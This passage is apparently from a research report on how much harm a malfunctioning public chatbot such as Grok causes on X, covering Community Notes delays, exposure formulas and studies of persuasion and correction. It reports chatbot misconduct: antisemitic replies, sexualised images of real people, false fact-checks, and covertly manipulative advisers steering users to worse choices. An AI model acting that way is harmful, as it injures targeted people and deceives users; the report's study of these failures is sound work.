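If only one side likes a note, the last term accounts for the good ratings and the helpfulness score stays low. The score rises if both sides like the note, because the slant can't account for those ratings. X shows the note under the post once the score reaches about 0.40.

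X's published ranking code doesn't lower a post in the feed for having a Community Note, so any effect the note has must come from how users react to it.

### What a note changes

In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) tracked 40,078 posts from March to June 2023 for which contributors had proposed notes. X later showed a note on 6,757 of them. The researchers compared each of these posts with a "synthetic control", a weighted average of posts whose notes never appeared. They chose the weights so that the control's views, replies, likes and reposts had grown much like the post's before the note appeared, and treated any later difference as the note's effect.

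In the 48 hours after a note appeared, posts gained 46.1% fewer reposts, 44.1% fewer likes, 21.9% fewer replies and 13.5% fewer views than their controls. Measured from the post's publication, the reductions were 11.6% for reposts, 13.3% for likes, 6.9% for replies and 5.5% for views.

The average post with a note received 2.73 million views, and the researchers estimate that it would have received 2.89 million without the note, about 160,000 more. Their percentages imply that about 1.7 million of the actual views came before the note was attached and 1 million came after, when the note was shown with the post. Removing the post at the moment the note was attached would have prevented about 1.2 million views, or 41% of the total. That is more than the earlier estimates for removal after a day, probably because a few very popular posts dominate this average, and such posts tend to get notes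 sooner.

Two other studies measured reposts. *Collaboratively Adding Context to Social Media Posts* (Renault, Restrepo-Amariles and Troussel-Clément, 2024) compared 575 posts whose notes scored just above the threshold for display with 711 whose notes fell just short. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026) used repost counts for 237,180 posts and matched those that had a visible note with similar ones that didn't.

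| Study | Period | Fall in reposts after the note | Fall in total reposts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slaughter and colleagues | March–June 2023 | 46% | 12% |
| Renault and colleagues | December 2022–December 2023 | 49% | 16–21% |
| Chuai and colleagues | October 2022–June 2024 | 61% | 15% |

The two columns differ because of timing. Suppose a post would collect 100 reposts and the note appears after the first 75. If the note halves the remaining 25, the total falls by only 12.5%.

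*Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (Chuai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) found no significant fall in reposts or likes when X opened the system to all American users in October 2022 and to the rest of the world that December. This result is still compatible with notes working well once they appear, because the study used each post's final totals, which mix the reposts before a note with those after it. Totals also vary so much between posts that a small reduction is hard to detect. In addition, the data ended in April 2023, and the 2026 study found that notes had less effect in the early months.

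Attached notes reduce reposts much more when they appear quickly. Slaughter and colleagues found that notes that appeared within 12 hours cut a post's total reposts by 24.9%, while those that took 23 to 47 hours cut them by 4.3%. Notes that took longer than 47 hours had almost no effect. Chuai and colleagues estimate that showing every note two hours after publication would have cut total reposts by 52.3%. That figure is less certain because only about one note in 20 appeared within four hours.

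Very late notes may also draw people back to an old post. Posts that got a note after 47 hours gained 13.6% more views than their controls over the next two days, but fewer likes and reposts.

### How long notes take

Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found a median of 15.3 hours between a post and its first helpful note. The mean was 65.7 hours because some notes took many days. In Chuai and colleagues' data, the median was 18.1 hours, but posts took an average of 6.25 hours to get half of the reposts they received in their first 36 hours.

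The delay has two parts, writing the note and rating it. For health posts up to August 2025, *Beyond the Crowd* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of 10.4 hours from the post to the first note and another 7.2 hours until contributors had rated a note helpful or unhelpful. In newer figures for health notes from *Better with Experience* (2026), the first wait was between 6.1 and 7.1 hours, depending on the type of post, and the second was between 6.4 and 7.3 hours. The samples may differ, but the comparison suggests that only the writing got faster.

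These medians leave out posts that never get a visible note, which are common even among widely seen falsehoods. *The trust-consensus paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025) examined 50 false or harmful posts about two American hurricanes in 2024, which together had over 111 million views. Only 10% had a visible note, and the median delay for those was 46 hours. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) reports that each one-point rise in how hard a claim is to check, on a scale of about one to five, lowered the rate at which posts got a helpful note by about 23%.

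### Did AI note writers shorten the wait?

In September 2025 X began letting AI programs propose Community Notes, while leaving the rating to people. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that a year later, the number of helpful notes per day from all writers had risen by 86%. They work on Community Notes and built its largest AI writer, the Community Writer, which in June 2026 wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that contributors rated helpful.

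The Community Writer also proposed the first note on 60% of the posts for which at least one other writer proposed a note. It can't start until a post enters one of X's candidate lists, which depend on user actions such as requesting a note or asking Grok whether the post is true. Even on the list that picks up posts soonest, the median post is already about three hours old when it enters.

Writing a note sooner doesn't make contributors rate it faster. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a report by the think tank R Street on the seven months to March 2026, found that X showed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones, but the median wait for a verdict was about the same, at 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 for human ones. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026), a field test of another AI writer, found that that writer's successful notes took a median of 7.38 hours to be rated helpful,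 compared with 5.90 for human notes, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) reports that contributors proposed 59% more notes in the first half of 2026 than in the second half of 2025. Total ratings barely changed, so each note received 35% fewer on average. A note effectively needs about ten ratings to appear, and Miller and colleagues found that 54% of undecided notes had fewer than that.

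The shortage is worst for Collaborative Notes, which X introduced in February 2026. An AI drafts these notes, and contributors help revise them. They attracted a median of five raters, and only 1.8% became visible, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026).

Rating has therefore become the main bottleneck, but better notes can produce more helpful results from the same number of ratings. The Community Writer produced 52% of helpful notes with only 22% of the ratings, partly by deleting notes that seemed likely to fail based on early ratings. More ratings wouldn't give every undecided note helpful status. R Street points out that some already have dozens of ratings, but only one side supports them.

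### Could notes keep up with a broken chatbot?

Arora and colleagues counted 1,860 pairs of a post and a helpful note among posts made in one week of May 2026, or about 266 a day across all of X. The invented chatbot from the start of this report publishes 300 harmful replies in ten hours. R Street counted 304 contributor ratings for every AI note that succeeded, including ratings given to failed notes. At that rate, correcting all 300 replies would take about 91,000 ratings, roughly half the number all contributors gave in a day.

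Most of the replies would never get that far. The median Grok reply has 44 impressions, so ten contributors are unlikely to see it, let alone rate a note on it. The few replies that draw large audiences are more likely to get notes, but usually late. A typical note appears after 15.3 hours, when a post has already had 92% of its first-day impressions on the illustrative curve for tweets.

A fault that makes a chatbot repeat one false claim would be easier to correct. X already copies notes onto other posts that contain the same image or video, which might help with screenshots that stay up after the original reply is gone. Arora and colleagues tested whether software could do the same for text by matching notes from X to posts on Bluesky, a rival network. In their final test, 72.6% of the matches were correct. One note might therefore have worked for many of Grok's "white genocide" replies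 in May 2025, but if a chatbot made a different mistake in every reply, each reply would need its own note.

If the chatbot is Grok, the Community Writer that writes the note could have the same fault, because it also runs on Grok models. It operates separately and has its own prompts, so a bad instruction given only to Grok's public account wouldn't affect it. A fault in the underlying model might affect both.

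### What the operator can do without waiting for a note

An operator can correct its own chatbot without contributors' approval by replying to each affected post as soon as it knows what went wrong. If it did this at the end of the 16-hour failure considered earlier, the corrections would accompany at most 24% of first-day impressions. Hiding the posts at that point would prevent that 24%, so correction is the weaker way to limit exposure.

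Hiding a post does nothing for people who have already seen it. Someone who asked Grok to check a medical claim and got a wrong answer may still believe the answer after it disappears. The operator could hide the wrong answer and send that person the right one, though how far corrections undo a false belief is a separate question. Corrections suit factual errors, but they can't undo an insult or a sexualised photograph of a real person.

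Public corrections can also backfire when few people have seen the original. Slaughter and colleagues found that posts with few reposts often gained slightly more attention after a note appeared. Hiding an obscure, abusive reply and writing privately to the people involved would avoid giving it a larger audience.

Published reports of Tay's and Grok's failures describe deletions and general apologies, but no systematic correction of individual replies. The closest case is a January 2026 message, possibly automatic, in which Grok's account expressed regret for a single image of two young girls.

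## How much harm does an exposure do?

Researchers can estimate harm from a count of impressions only if they know how much harm a single view does, and that varies greatly with the type of content. Most views of a false claim probably don't change anyone's mind, but a sexualised picture of a real person can do damage before any stranger sees it.

### Multiplying views by their effect

The clearest method for false claims comes from research on vaccines. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, estimated how far links on Facebook had put Americans off COVID-19 vaccines. In experiments with 18,725 people, they measured how vaccine content changed a person's intention to have the vaccine. Testing every link this way would have been impractical, so they used crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to predict the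 effects of 13,206 links. They then combined each link's effect with its audience:

total effect = sum over all links of (views × effect per view)

Suppose a crude falsehood gets 1,000 views and lowers each viewer's intention by one point on a 100-point scale, for a total effect of 1,000 points. A milder, misleading story that lowers intention by 0.2 points but gets 230,000 views has a total effect of 46,000 points.

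Links that fact-checkers had flagged as false did more harm per view, but relatively few people saw them. Unflagged links that encouraged doubts about vaccines had 46 times the total effect of the flagged ones, according to Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation*. One was a Chicago Tribune story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a COVID vaccination. More than 50 million Facebook users saw it, and it got over six times as many views as all the flagged content combined, according to CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

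These totals measure intentions, which people don't always act on. In an exploratory calculation, Allen and colleagues estimated that up to three million more Americans might have had the vaccine if Facebook users hadn't seen the sceptical content. The method also assumes that people scrolling through Facebook respond like participants in an experiment, who have more reason to read carefully.

The same calculation works for a chatbot, but only with an invented effect per view. Suppose a bot posts 300 false replies. One gets 94,000 impressions, as a Grok reply did in July 2025, and the other 299 get 44 each, the median for Grok. If one impression in 100 convinces somebody, the popular reply convinces 940 people and the others convince about 130 in total. But if the popular reply is so absurd that nobody believes it, the total falls to about 130. An operator that searches for the most shocking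 replies could therefore miss a plausible error with a large audience, which would be the closest chatbot equivalent of the Tribune story.

### Do most people see enough to change their minds?

A large number of views can still be a tiny part of what people see. In the first quarter of 2023, the 20 most-viewed Facebook posts in the United States had a total of 776 million views, or 0.04% of all views there. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues use this figure in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024) to argue that the public overestimates how much false and extremist content the average person sees.

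Most of the exposure falls on a small minority. During and just after the 2016 US election campaign, 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites. Many heavy viewers look for such material. People who watched extremist YouTube channels often subscribed to them or followed links from other sites, and only 0.4% of YouTube's recommendations led to such channels. Budak and colleagues add that effects on attitudes tend to fade quickly, so harm is more likely to build up among heavy viewers than among people who occasionally see a false post.

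On this evidence, a 16-hour chatbot failure would barely change public opinion. But Grok's audience only partly fits the pattern. In July 2025, some users asked it for more extremism, while others came across its replies in conversations about other topics.

The evidence also comes mostly from the United States and Western Europe. In 2020, only 13% of the hours Facebook spent finding, labelling and removing false content went to countries outside the United States, so people there may see more of it. Some researchers reject the reassuring view. In a Nature commentary described by Scientific American, they call online misinformation a bigger threat to democracy than people think. That dispute is about misinformation in general, and even a large overall threat wouldn't mean that one day of bad replies has a lasting effect on opinion.

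### What remains after a correction

A false claim keeps some of its influence after it is corrected, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) summarises meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, on correcting conspiracy theories and related misinformation. Corrections have reliable but usually modest effects, which often shrink or vanish among committed believers.

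People who are less committed to a belief may be easier to correct. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans talk with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. They told the chatbot to argue either for or against the theory. It could raise belief as well as lower it, but later corrections reversed the rise. The people it had persuaded to believe the theory wrote much the same mock social media posts as before, which suggests that a misled reader won't necessarily pass the claim on.

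In an experiment, researchers can make sure that the people they misled see the correction, but on X, many readers of a false reply never return to the thread. If a correction reached a quarter of the people the reply had convinced and changed the minds of half of those, seven in eight would still believe the claim.

In an American experiment, users formed more false memories and kept fewer correct ones when a chatbot worked slight misinformation into its conversations (described in Hedrih, 2026, *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*). A person who remembers a false detail as their own knowledge has no reason to check whether the chatbot's operator has corrected it.

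### Political persuasion

A faulty chatbot can also push a political view, as Grok did when it brought up "white genocide" in May 2025. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign adverts, although Grok was the least persuasive of the seven.

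Most such experiments assign people to a conversation about a political topic, but a chatbot can't assign topics to its users. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

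The eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the one open conversation shifted it by 21 points. In standard deviations, which measure how widely opinions vary, the shifts were 0.034 and 0.36. The covert effect may be small partly because people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot. But people would also seldom discuss the slanted topic with most chatbots that have a hidden slant, so the result is still a fair guide to the effect of such a chatbot.

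Even the effects of open persuasion mostly wear off. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI moved opinions by 12.9 points immediately after a conversation. When they contacted the participants again in September 2026, 1.9 points remained. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that, despite such strong results in studies, there is no evidence of AI persuasion on a similar scale in the real world.

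Reading a bot's public reply differs from both encountering the covert chatbot and having the open conversation. A reader may see only one of Grok's replies rather than an eight-week campaign, and Grok does not respond to the reader's objections as it would in a conversation. But Grok makes its argument openly, usually about a post the reader is already looking at. The effect could therefore be larger than 1 point, but is very unlikely to approach 21.

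People who read a public reply have no dialogue with the chatbot, but this may matter less than one would expect. In two experiments on conspiracy beliefs with 2,193 people, Costello, Pennycook and Rand changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The chatbot still persuaded people when it sent a single message instead of holding a dialogue, and when its answers were half the usual length. Only telling it to persuade without facts or arguments weakened the effect substantially. However, the single message addressed the participant's own reasons for believing the theory, while a public reply addresses at most the reasons of the user who asked.

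Another comparison is a study in PNAS Nexus whose participants only read what a chatbot had written. Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, reports that AI-written summaries of historical events slightly shifted readers' social and political opinions, even when the facts were accurate.

### Do people believe Grok's fact-checks?

There is direct evidence for one kind of public reply, the fact-check. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) showed 1,592 Americans fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity. The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. When participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, Democrats and Republicans reacted differently to it, which didn't happen with Perplexity. On X, everyone can see that a reply comes from Grok, so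 an average effect probably understates the effect on users who trust it.

If people believe Grok when it is right, they may also believe it when it is wrong. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), an experiment with an older model, found that people became less likely to believe true headlines that the AI had wrongly labelled false. They also became more likely to believe false headlines when the AI was unsure about them. A fault that made Grok hesitant could therefore mislead people even if it never stated anything false.

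Readers often can't check a chatbot's verdict from its reply alone. Wack and Warren found that when users asked Grok to verify something, only 30.4% of its answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence.

Publicity about a failure might make readers more sceptical. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss with ChatGPT an economic misconception they held. The chatbot changed fewer minds when the researchers first described it as biased against the participant's party. If a scandal has the same effect, people will be less likely to believe Grok's next error, but also its correct fact-checks.

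### Hate speech

A hateful reply can harm the people it attacks and influence everyone else who reads it. The main worries about these other readers are that the reply spreads prejudice among them or encourages them to commit violence. Budak and colleagues are sceptical of most claims about mass persuasion, but they still describe the evidence linking social media to hate crimes as worrying. That evidence concerns social media as a whole, so it can't be used to estimate the effect of each view of a chatbot's post.

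Experiments have mostly tested whether chatbots can reduce prejudice. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 Americans who believed an antisemitic conspiracy theory and found that short dialogues with a chatbot weakened the belief. Chatbots have also proved able to promote conspiracy theories, so a malfunctioning one could probably strengthen antisemitic beliefs too. But much of what Grok posted in July 2025 was praise of Hitler or insults, with little argument. Persuasion without facts has had weak results, which suggests that such posts convert few people, though they may embolden those who already agree.

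Violence is so rare that an average effect on viewers would barely reflect it. Suppose one viewer in a million acts on a hateful post. A post with 94,000 viewers would have about a 9% chance of leading to an attack, and one with 44 viewers would have about a 0.004% chance. The risk also depends on who the viewers are, since a hundred people in an extremist group may be more dangerous than thousands of ordinary users.

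The total view count is a poor guide to how much a post harms the people it attacks. A Jewish user who reads a post in which Grok expresses admiration for Hitler can feel threatened without believing any of it. The view count doesn't measure how many readers belong to the targeted group or how the post affected them. Blue Square Alliance Against Hate's record of reactions on X leaves out anyone who was frightened but said nothing.

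When a reply accuses a named person, as one of Grok's did in July 2025, the danger comes from strangers who decide to punish that person. One such stranger is enough to cause harm, so the reply needs to be removed quickly even if few people have seen it.

### Sexualised images of real people

The harm starts as soon as the image exists. From then on, the woman in it can't control who keeps a copy, and deleting the post doesn't remove the copies. A low view count is little comfort, because her employer or a classmate could be among the viewers. She may also suffer just from learning that somebody made the image.

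The law can punish someone for producing sexual abuse images of children even if nobody else sees them. Masnick and Bode, who write for the technology site Techdirt, report that police have arrested several people for using Grok to produce such material. Some of those cases began with reports from X to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material. Other people are suing the company over images that Grok made without consent.

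The number of images is therefore a better measure of this harm than the number of views, and the number of people shown in the images would be better still. Nobody knows how many different people appear in the roughly three million sexualised images that Grok posted. Deleting every image within an hour would have greatly reduced the audience, but Grok would still have made all three million.

More views add to the harm. An image that spreads through a school does more damage than one that only its maker sees, and every viewer could save it. But doubling the views doesn't double the harm, because a hundred strangers may add less than the first viewer who knows the victim.

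### Dangerous advice

Advice about medicines, self-harm or hunger can cause the most serious harm even if only one person sees it, because the person who asked may be about to act on the answer. Suppose a faulty update makes ChatGPT give dangerous answers to a question that one user in a million asks each week. With the 500 million weekly users it had in April 2025, about 70 people a day would receive such an answer. Over the three days that OpenAI took to recognise the sycophancy problem, more than 200 people would receive one, and none of the answers would have a public view count.

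People don't always notice that advice is bad. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to rate their options in everyday decisions before and after consulting an AI adviser. The decisions included choosing a weight-loss medication and coping with low self-esteem. Some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option. These advisers shifted preferences towards the worse options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones, according to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026). Between 76% and 87% of the people these advisers misled still called them helpful.

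The decisions were hypothetical, and an accidental fault may be less persuasive than an adviser instructed to mislead. But dangerous advice that gets such high ratings may go undetected until somebody has been harmed if the operator relies on complaints and thumbs-down ratings. Participants in the conspiracy experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues likewise rated the chatbot as more informative when it promoted the theory than when it debunked it.

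### Which delay matters most?

Slow detection usually means slow removal too. The table gives the delay that an operator would gain most from shortening.

| Kind of harm | What it mainly grows with | Delay that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | Views, weighted by how many people each view convinces | Removal latency of the most-viewed plausible replies |
| Political persuasion | Repeated exposure and direct conversations | Detection latency, because a slight slant can go unnoticed for weeks |
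| Hate speech against a group | Views, especially by members of the group and by people inclined to violence | Detection and response latency, then removal latency |
| Attacks on a named person | The worst single case | Removal latency, even for posts with few views |
| Sexualised images of real people | Outputs | Detection and response latency, because removal comes after the harm has begun |
| Dangerous advice | The worst single case | Detection latency, because nobody can withdraw advice that a user has already followed |

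## How much exposure builds up before a failure is caught?

Nobody has published the total number of views for a chatbot failure, but five quantities determine it: how many replies the bot posts, what share of them are harmful, how many views a harmful reply gets, how quickly those views arrive and how long the failure lasts. If the bot posts harmful replies at a steady rate, they gain about the same number of views every hour once the failure has lasted several times as long as a reply takes to get half its views. After that point, stopping the bot sooner usually prevents more exposure than deleting its posts. For real failures, researchers have rough figures for most of these quantities, but not for the harmful share.

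### The formula

Suppose a bot posts N replies an hour and a fraction p of them are harmful. Each harmful reply would get v impressions over its lifetime if nobody deleted it, and F(a) is the fraction of those impressions it has received by age a. The operator stops the bot and deletes the harmful replies T hours after the failure begins.

A reply posted s hours into the failure is T − s hours old when the operator deletes it, so it has had v × F(T − s) impressions. Adding these up for every moment from the start of the failure to the end gives:

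exposure = N × p × v × ∫₀ᵀ F(T − s) ds

The result counts impressions, not reach.

If views decay exponentially with a half-life of h, the formula becomes:

exposure = N × p × v × [T − τ × (1 − 2^(−T/h))], where τ = h ÷ ln 2

Here τ is the average age of a post when somebody views it. For a half-life of 80 minutes, τ is about 115 minutes, or 1.92 hours.

### An invented bot

Suppose a bot posts 50,000 replies an hour, 1% of them are harmful, and each harmful reply would eventually get 100 views, half of them in the first 80 minutes. The 80-minute figure comes from human tweets, and the other figures are invented. The bot would produce 500 harmful replies an hour, and each hour's harmful replies would eventually get 50,000 views in total.

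| Hours until the bot stops | Harmful replies | Views by then | Views that immediate deletion prevents | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 11,000 | 39,000 | 78% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 38,000 | 62,000 | 62% |
| 4 | 2,000 | 116,000 | 84,000 | 42% |
| 8 | 4,000 | 305,000 | 95,000 | 24% |
| 16 | 8,000 | 704,000 | 96,000 | 12% |
| 24 | 12,000 | 1,104,000 | 96,000 | 8% |

In the first hours, views grow faster than the failure's duration because the number of posts is rising and earlier posts are still gaining views. Doubling the duration from one hour to two more than triples the views, while doubling it from eight hours to 16 multiplies them by only 2.3.

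Total views grow at a rate of N × p × v × F(T). After 80 minutes, F is 50% and the bot's harmful replies are gaining 25,000 views an hour. After eight hours, F is 98% and they are gaining about 49,000 an hour. The rate then levels off at about 50,000 views an hour, because the oldest posts are getting almost no new views and new posts take their place.

The number of views that deletion can prevent levels off for the same reason, at about 96,000 (50,000 an hour × 1.92 hours), and stays there even if the failure lasts a week. Late in the failure, only posts from the last few hours have many views still to come.

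Deleting every harmful reply the moment the bot stops prevents about as many views as stopping the bot 1.92 hours earlier and deleting nothing. If the operator stops the bot after 16 hours but waits an hour to delete the replies, the replies gain another 39,000 views. A second hour adds 23,000, and each later hour adds fewer. Each hour of delay in stopping the bot adds 50,000 views, however long the delay lasts.

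Pausing the invented bot while staff investigate for three hours would prevent 150,000 harmful views, but it would also leave users without 150,000 replies, 148,500 of which would have been harmless. That seems worthwhile for abuse or dangerous advice, but less clearly so for a fault that makes the bot slightly too flattering.

### What happens when the assumptions change?

Exposure is proportional to N, p and v, so doubling any one of them doubles it. If p and v could each be three times too high or too low, the exposure estimate could be nine times too high or too low. Changes to the other assumptions have less obvious effects.

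| Assumption | Total views if the bot stops after 8 hours | Total views if it stops after 16 hours | Share prevented by deletion at 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original invented bot | 305,000 | 704,000 | 12% |
| Logarithmic curve for tweets, first-day views only | 256,000 | 606,000 | 24% |
| One extra post with a million views, published after 1 hour | 1.28 million | 1.70 million | 5% |
| One extra post with a million views, published after 15 hours | 305,000 | 1.11 million | 38% |
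| Surviving copies get half as many views as the originals would | 505,000 | 1.10 million | 8% |
| Harmful replies per hour double every 4 hours | 578,000 | 3.17 million | 27% |
| Half-life of 3 days | 15,000 | 59,000 | 93% |

Exponential decay is a simplification. When Pfeffer and colleagues fitted curves to individual tweets, some quickly ran out of new viewers, while others kept gaining views along a logarithmic curve. The second group received 29% more views on average after 24 hours. With the logarithmic curve, deletion prevents twice as large a share of views as in the original example, but views still grow by more than 40,000 an hour after the first eight hours.

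The 80-minute half-life is also a median that counts every tweet equally. The formula should use a curve weighted by views, and most views go to a few popular posts, which may keep drawing views for longer. With the mean half-life of 132 minutes, deleting a post at 16 hours would prevent about 20% of views.

Even if posts average 100 views each, their audiences can be very uneven. A single extra post with a million views would have more than the other 8,000 combined, and the number of views prevented by deletion would depend mainly on when that post appeared. If the bot published it an hour before the operator stepped in, deleting it would prevent about 595,000 views, six times as many as deleting all the others.

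Such posts appear unpredictably, but a shorter failure leaves less time for one. If a fault produces one on average every 16 hours, at random moments, a 16-hour failure has a 63% chance of including at least one, and an eight-hour failure has a 39% chance. Real chatbot posts can get audiences this large. CJID's *AI Chatbots and the Spread of Disinformation Part 1*, citing the Guardian, reports that millions of users viewed one of Grok's posts.

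The table assumes that nobody removes copies of the bot's posts, so deleting the originals doesn't reduce the copies' views and prevents only 8% of the total. Stopping the bot after eight hours instead of 16 still cuts exposure by more than half, because people can't copy posts that never appeared.

A mistake by Grok in June 2025 shows how a screenshot can keep a false claim going. After California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted photographs of National Guard troops sleeping on a floor, Grok wrongly told users that the photographs dated from 2021. According to Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds*, one user cited a screenshot of a Grok reply to accuse Newsom of sharing fake photos. Two days after Grok corrected itself, another user still insisted that the photographs came from Afghanistan.

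The original example assumes a steady flow of harmful replies, but people who hear about a fault may try to trigger it, which can raise both N and p. Suppose the invented bot's flow grows from 500 harmful replies an hour to 8,000 after 16 hours. Stopping it at eight hours instead of 16 prevents 82% of the views, and the last of the 16 hours alone adds about 550,000 views. Deletion also prevents a larger share of views than in the original example, because more of the posts are new.

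In July 2025, an instruction to match users' tone made Grok more likely to answer hateful requests with hateful replies. Migliarini and colleagues found a similar weakness in ordinary use, where toxic replies usually followed crude language from the user or a request to play a character.

Kiley reports in *Never a dull moment on this platform* that a post showing one of Grok's remarks about Jewish people began to go viral on the Tuesday. No source measures how many users then tried to get more such remarks from it, so the doubling every four hours is a guess. The doubling also can't continue for long, because the harmful share can't exceed 100% and the number of users willing to provoke the bot is limited.

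Lee and colleagues measured the half-lives of political YouTube videos in days, and few videos had stopped gaining views after 120 days. If a bot's posts had a half-life of three days, they would have received only 7% of their eventual views when the bot stopped after 16 hours. Deleting them then would prevent the other 93%, and deleting them several hours later would prevent almost as much. The advantage of stopping a bot over deleting its posts therefore depends on how quickly posts on X gather their audience, and doesn't apply to every platform.

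### How close is the invented bot to Grok?

*Grok in the Wild*, by Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, has the best figures for Grok, based on a count of its public replies from mid-August to mid-November 2025. Grok posted an average of 13,088 replies an hour, about a quarter as many as the invented bot. It answered 62% of the requests it received.

N can nearly double within days as demand changes. Users posted more than 7.1 million requests in the last seven days of August, or about 42,000 an hour, compared with an average of 23,194 over the whole period. The surge began around the time Grok's account posted a marketing video that got more than 78 million views, but Mei and colleagues can't say whether the video caused it.

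They also found that a sample of English-language replies had a median of 20 views and a mean of 147 after 48 hours. The formula uses the mean because total views equal the mean multiplied by the number of posts. Using the median would give a total about seven times too low. The invented bot's 100 views per reply is therefore a reasonable figure for ordinary replies.

The mean is uncertain. Replies in Mei and colleagues' sample averaged 0.78 likes, while those collected by Migliarini and colleagues averaged 38.8, about 50 times as many. Migliarini and colleagues warn that their method may have favoured busy or controversial conversations. Mei and colleagues spread their sample across the day in proportion to how much people used Grok, so it is probably the better guide to a typical reply. But a failure that occurs in busy, controversial threads could have a much higher v.

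The average may also leave out harmful replies, because Mei and colleagues could retrieve only 85% of the replies after 48 hours. In most of the missing cases they checked, the user's request was gone too, so those deletions probably had little to do with moderation. But if X had quickly removed a harmful reply that many people had seen, the average would not include its views.

Researchers haven't measured F for Grok, so its value has to come from the human tweets of January 2023. They also haven't measured p, the harmful share of replies, during a failure. The only available figure is the 0.09% of replies that Migliarini and colleagues' filter flagged over seven months. That filter looked for toxic language, not false claims or bad advice.

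With Grok's measured values for N and v, each percentage point of replies that are harmful means about 131 harmful replies an hour, which would eventually get about 19,000 views. For the invented bot, the figure is 50,000 views.

### What can we say about 8 July 2025?

The available counts allow only very wide bounds for Grok's antisemitic failure. The closest count of requests is from a month earlier, when users called on Grok 2.3 million times between 5 and 12 June, according to Al Jazeera. That is about 13,700 requests an hour over seven days. Grok would have posted about 8,500 replies an hour if it answered 62% of requests, as it did that autumn, or 13,700 if it answered all of them. Over 16 hours, the total would be between 136,000 and 219,000 replies of every kind.

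*@Grok Is This True?* suggests a lower number. It reports that English-language fact-checking requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with Grok and Perplexity from February to September 2025. That implies 20 to 22 million interactions in eight months, or fewer than 4,000 an hour. The studies may count interactions differently, or this total may cover only English. Either way, N for early July could be wrong by a factor of two or three.

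At an average of 147 views per reply, each 1% of replies that were harmful would account for 200,000 to 320,000 views, before any reduction from deletion. This estimate uses the reply counts based on Al Jazeera's figure. If 1% to 5% of replies were harmful, the total would be 200,000 to 1.6 million views. But the 1% to 5% range is a guess, and harmful replies may have drawn larger audiences than ordinary ones. The one reply with a recorded count had about 94,000 impressions, as many as 640 average replies.

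With that reply alone, the failure drew at least 94,000 impressions. There is no useful maximum. The total would have been about 32 million if every reply in those 16 hours had been harmful and drawn an average audience, but nobody suggests that every reply was harmful.

If the failure began with the earlier change to Grok's published instructions, which Al Jazeera dates to 6 July, it lasted between 39 and 63 hours. Exposure would then have been roughly three to four times as high at a constant rate, but a constant rate is unlikely because reports of the antisemitic replies multiplied only on 8 July.

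Mei and colleagues' hourly counts from August also show that people used Grok much more during the hours of the day covered by the second half of xAI's 16-hour period than during those covered by the first. If July followed the same pattern and the harmful share of replies was constant, about 59% of the harmful replies appeared in the last eight hours.

xAI's staff knew about the problem for some of that time. In its apology, quoted by Willison (2025), the company wrote that it had observed undesired responses on the morning of 8 July and immediately begun investigating. Even if "morning" means just before noon, Grok kept posting for another three hours. By the August pattern, those three hours would have produced about 22% of the harmful replies. An operator that paused the bot first and investigated afterwards would have prevented them.

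xAI was still deleting posts that evening, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), published at 6.08 p.m. California time. The announcement on Grok's account included no count of the posts.

To replace these bounds with an estimate, researchers would need to know how many replies Grok posted in each hour of the failure, what share were harmful, when X deleted each harmful reply, and how many views it had by then. X should have most of these figures in its records, but they would not include views of screenshots.

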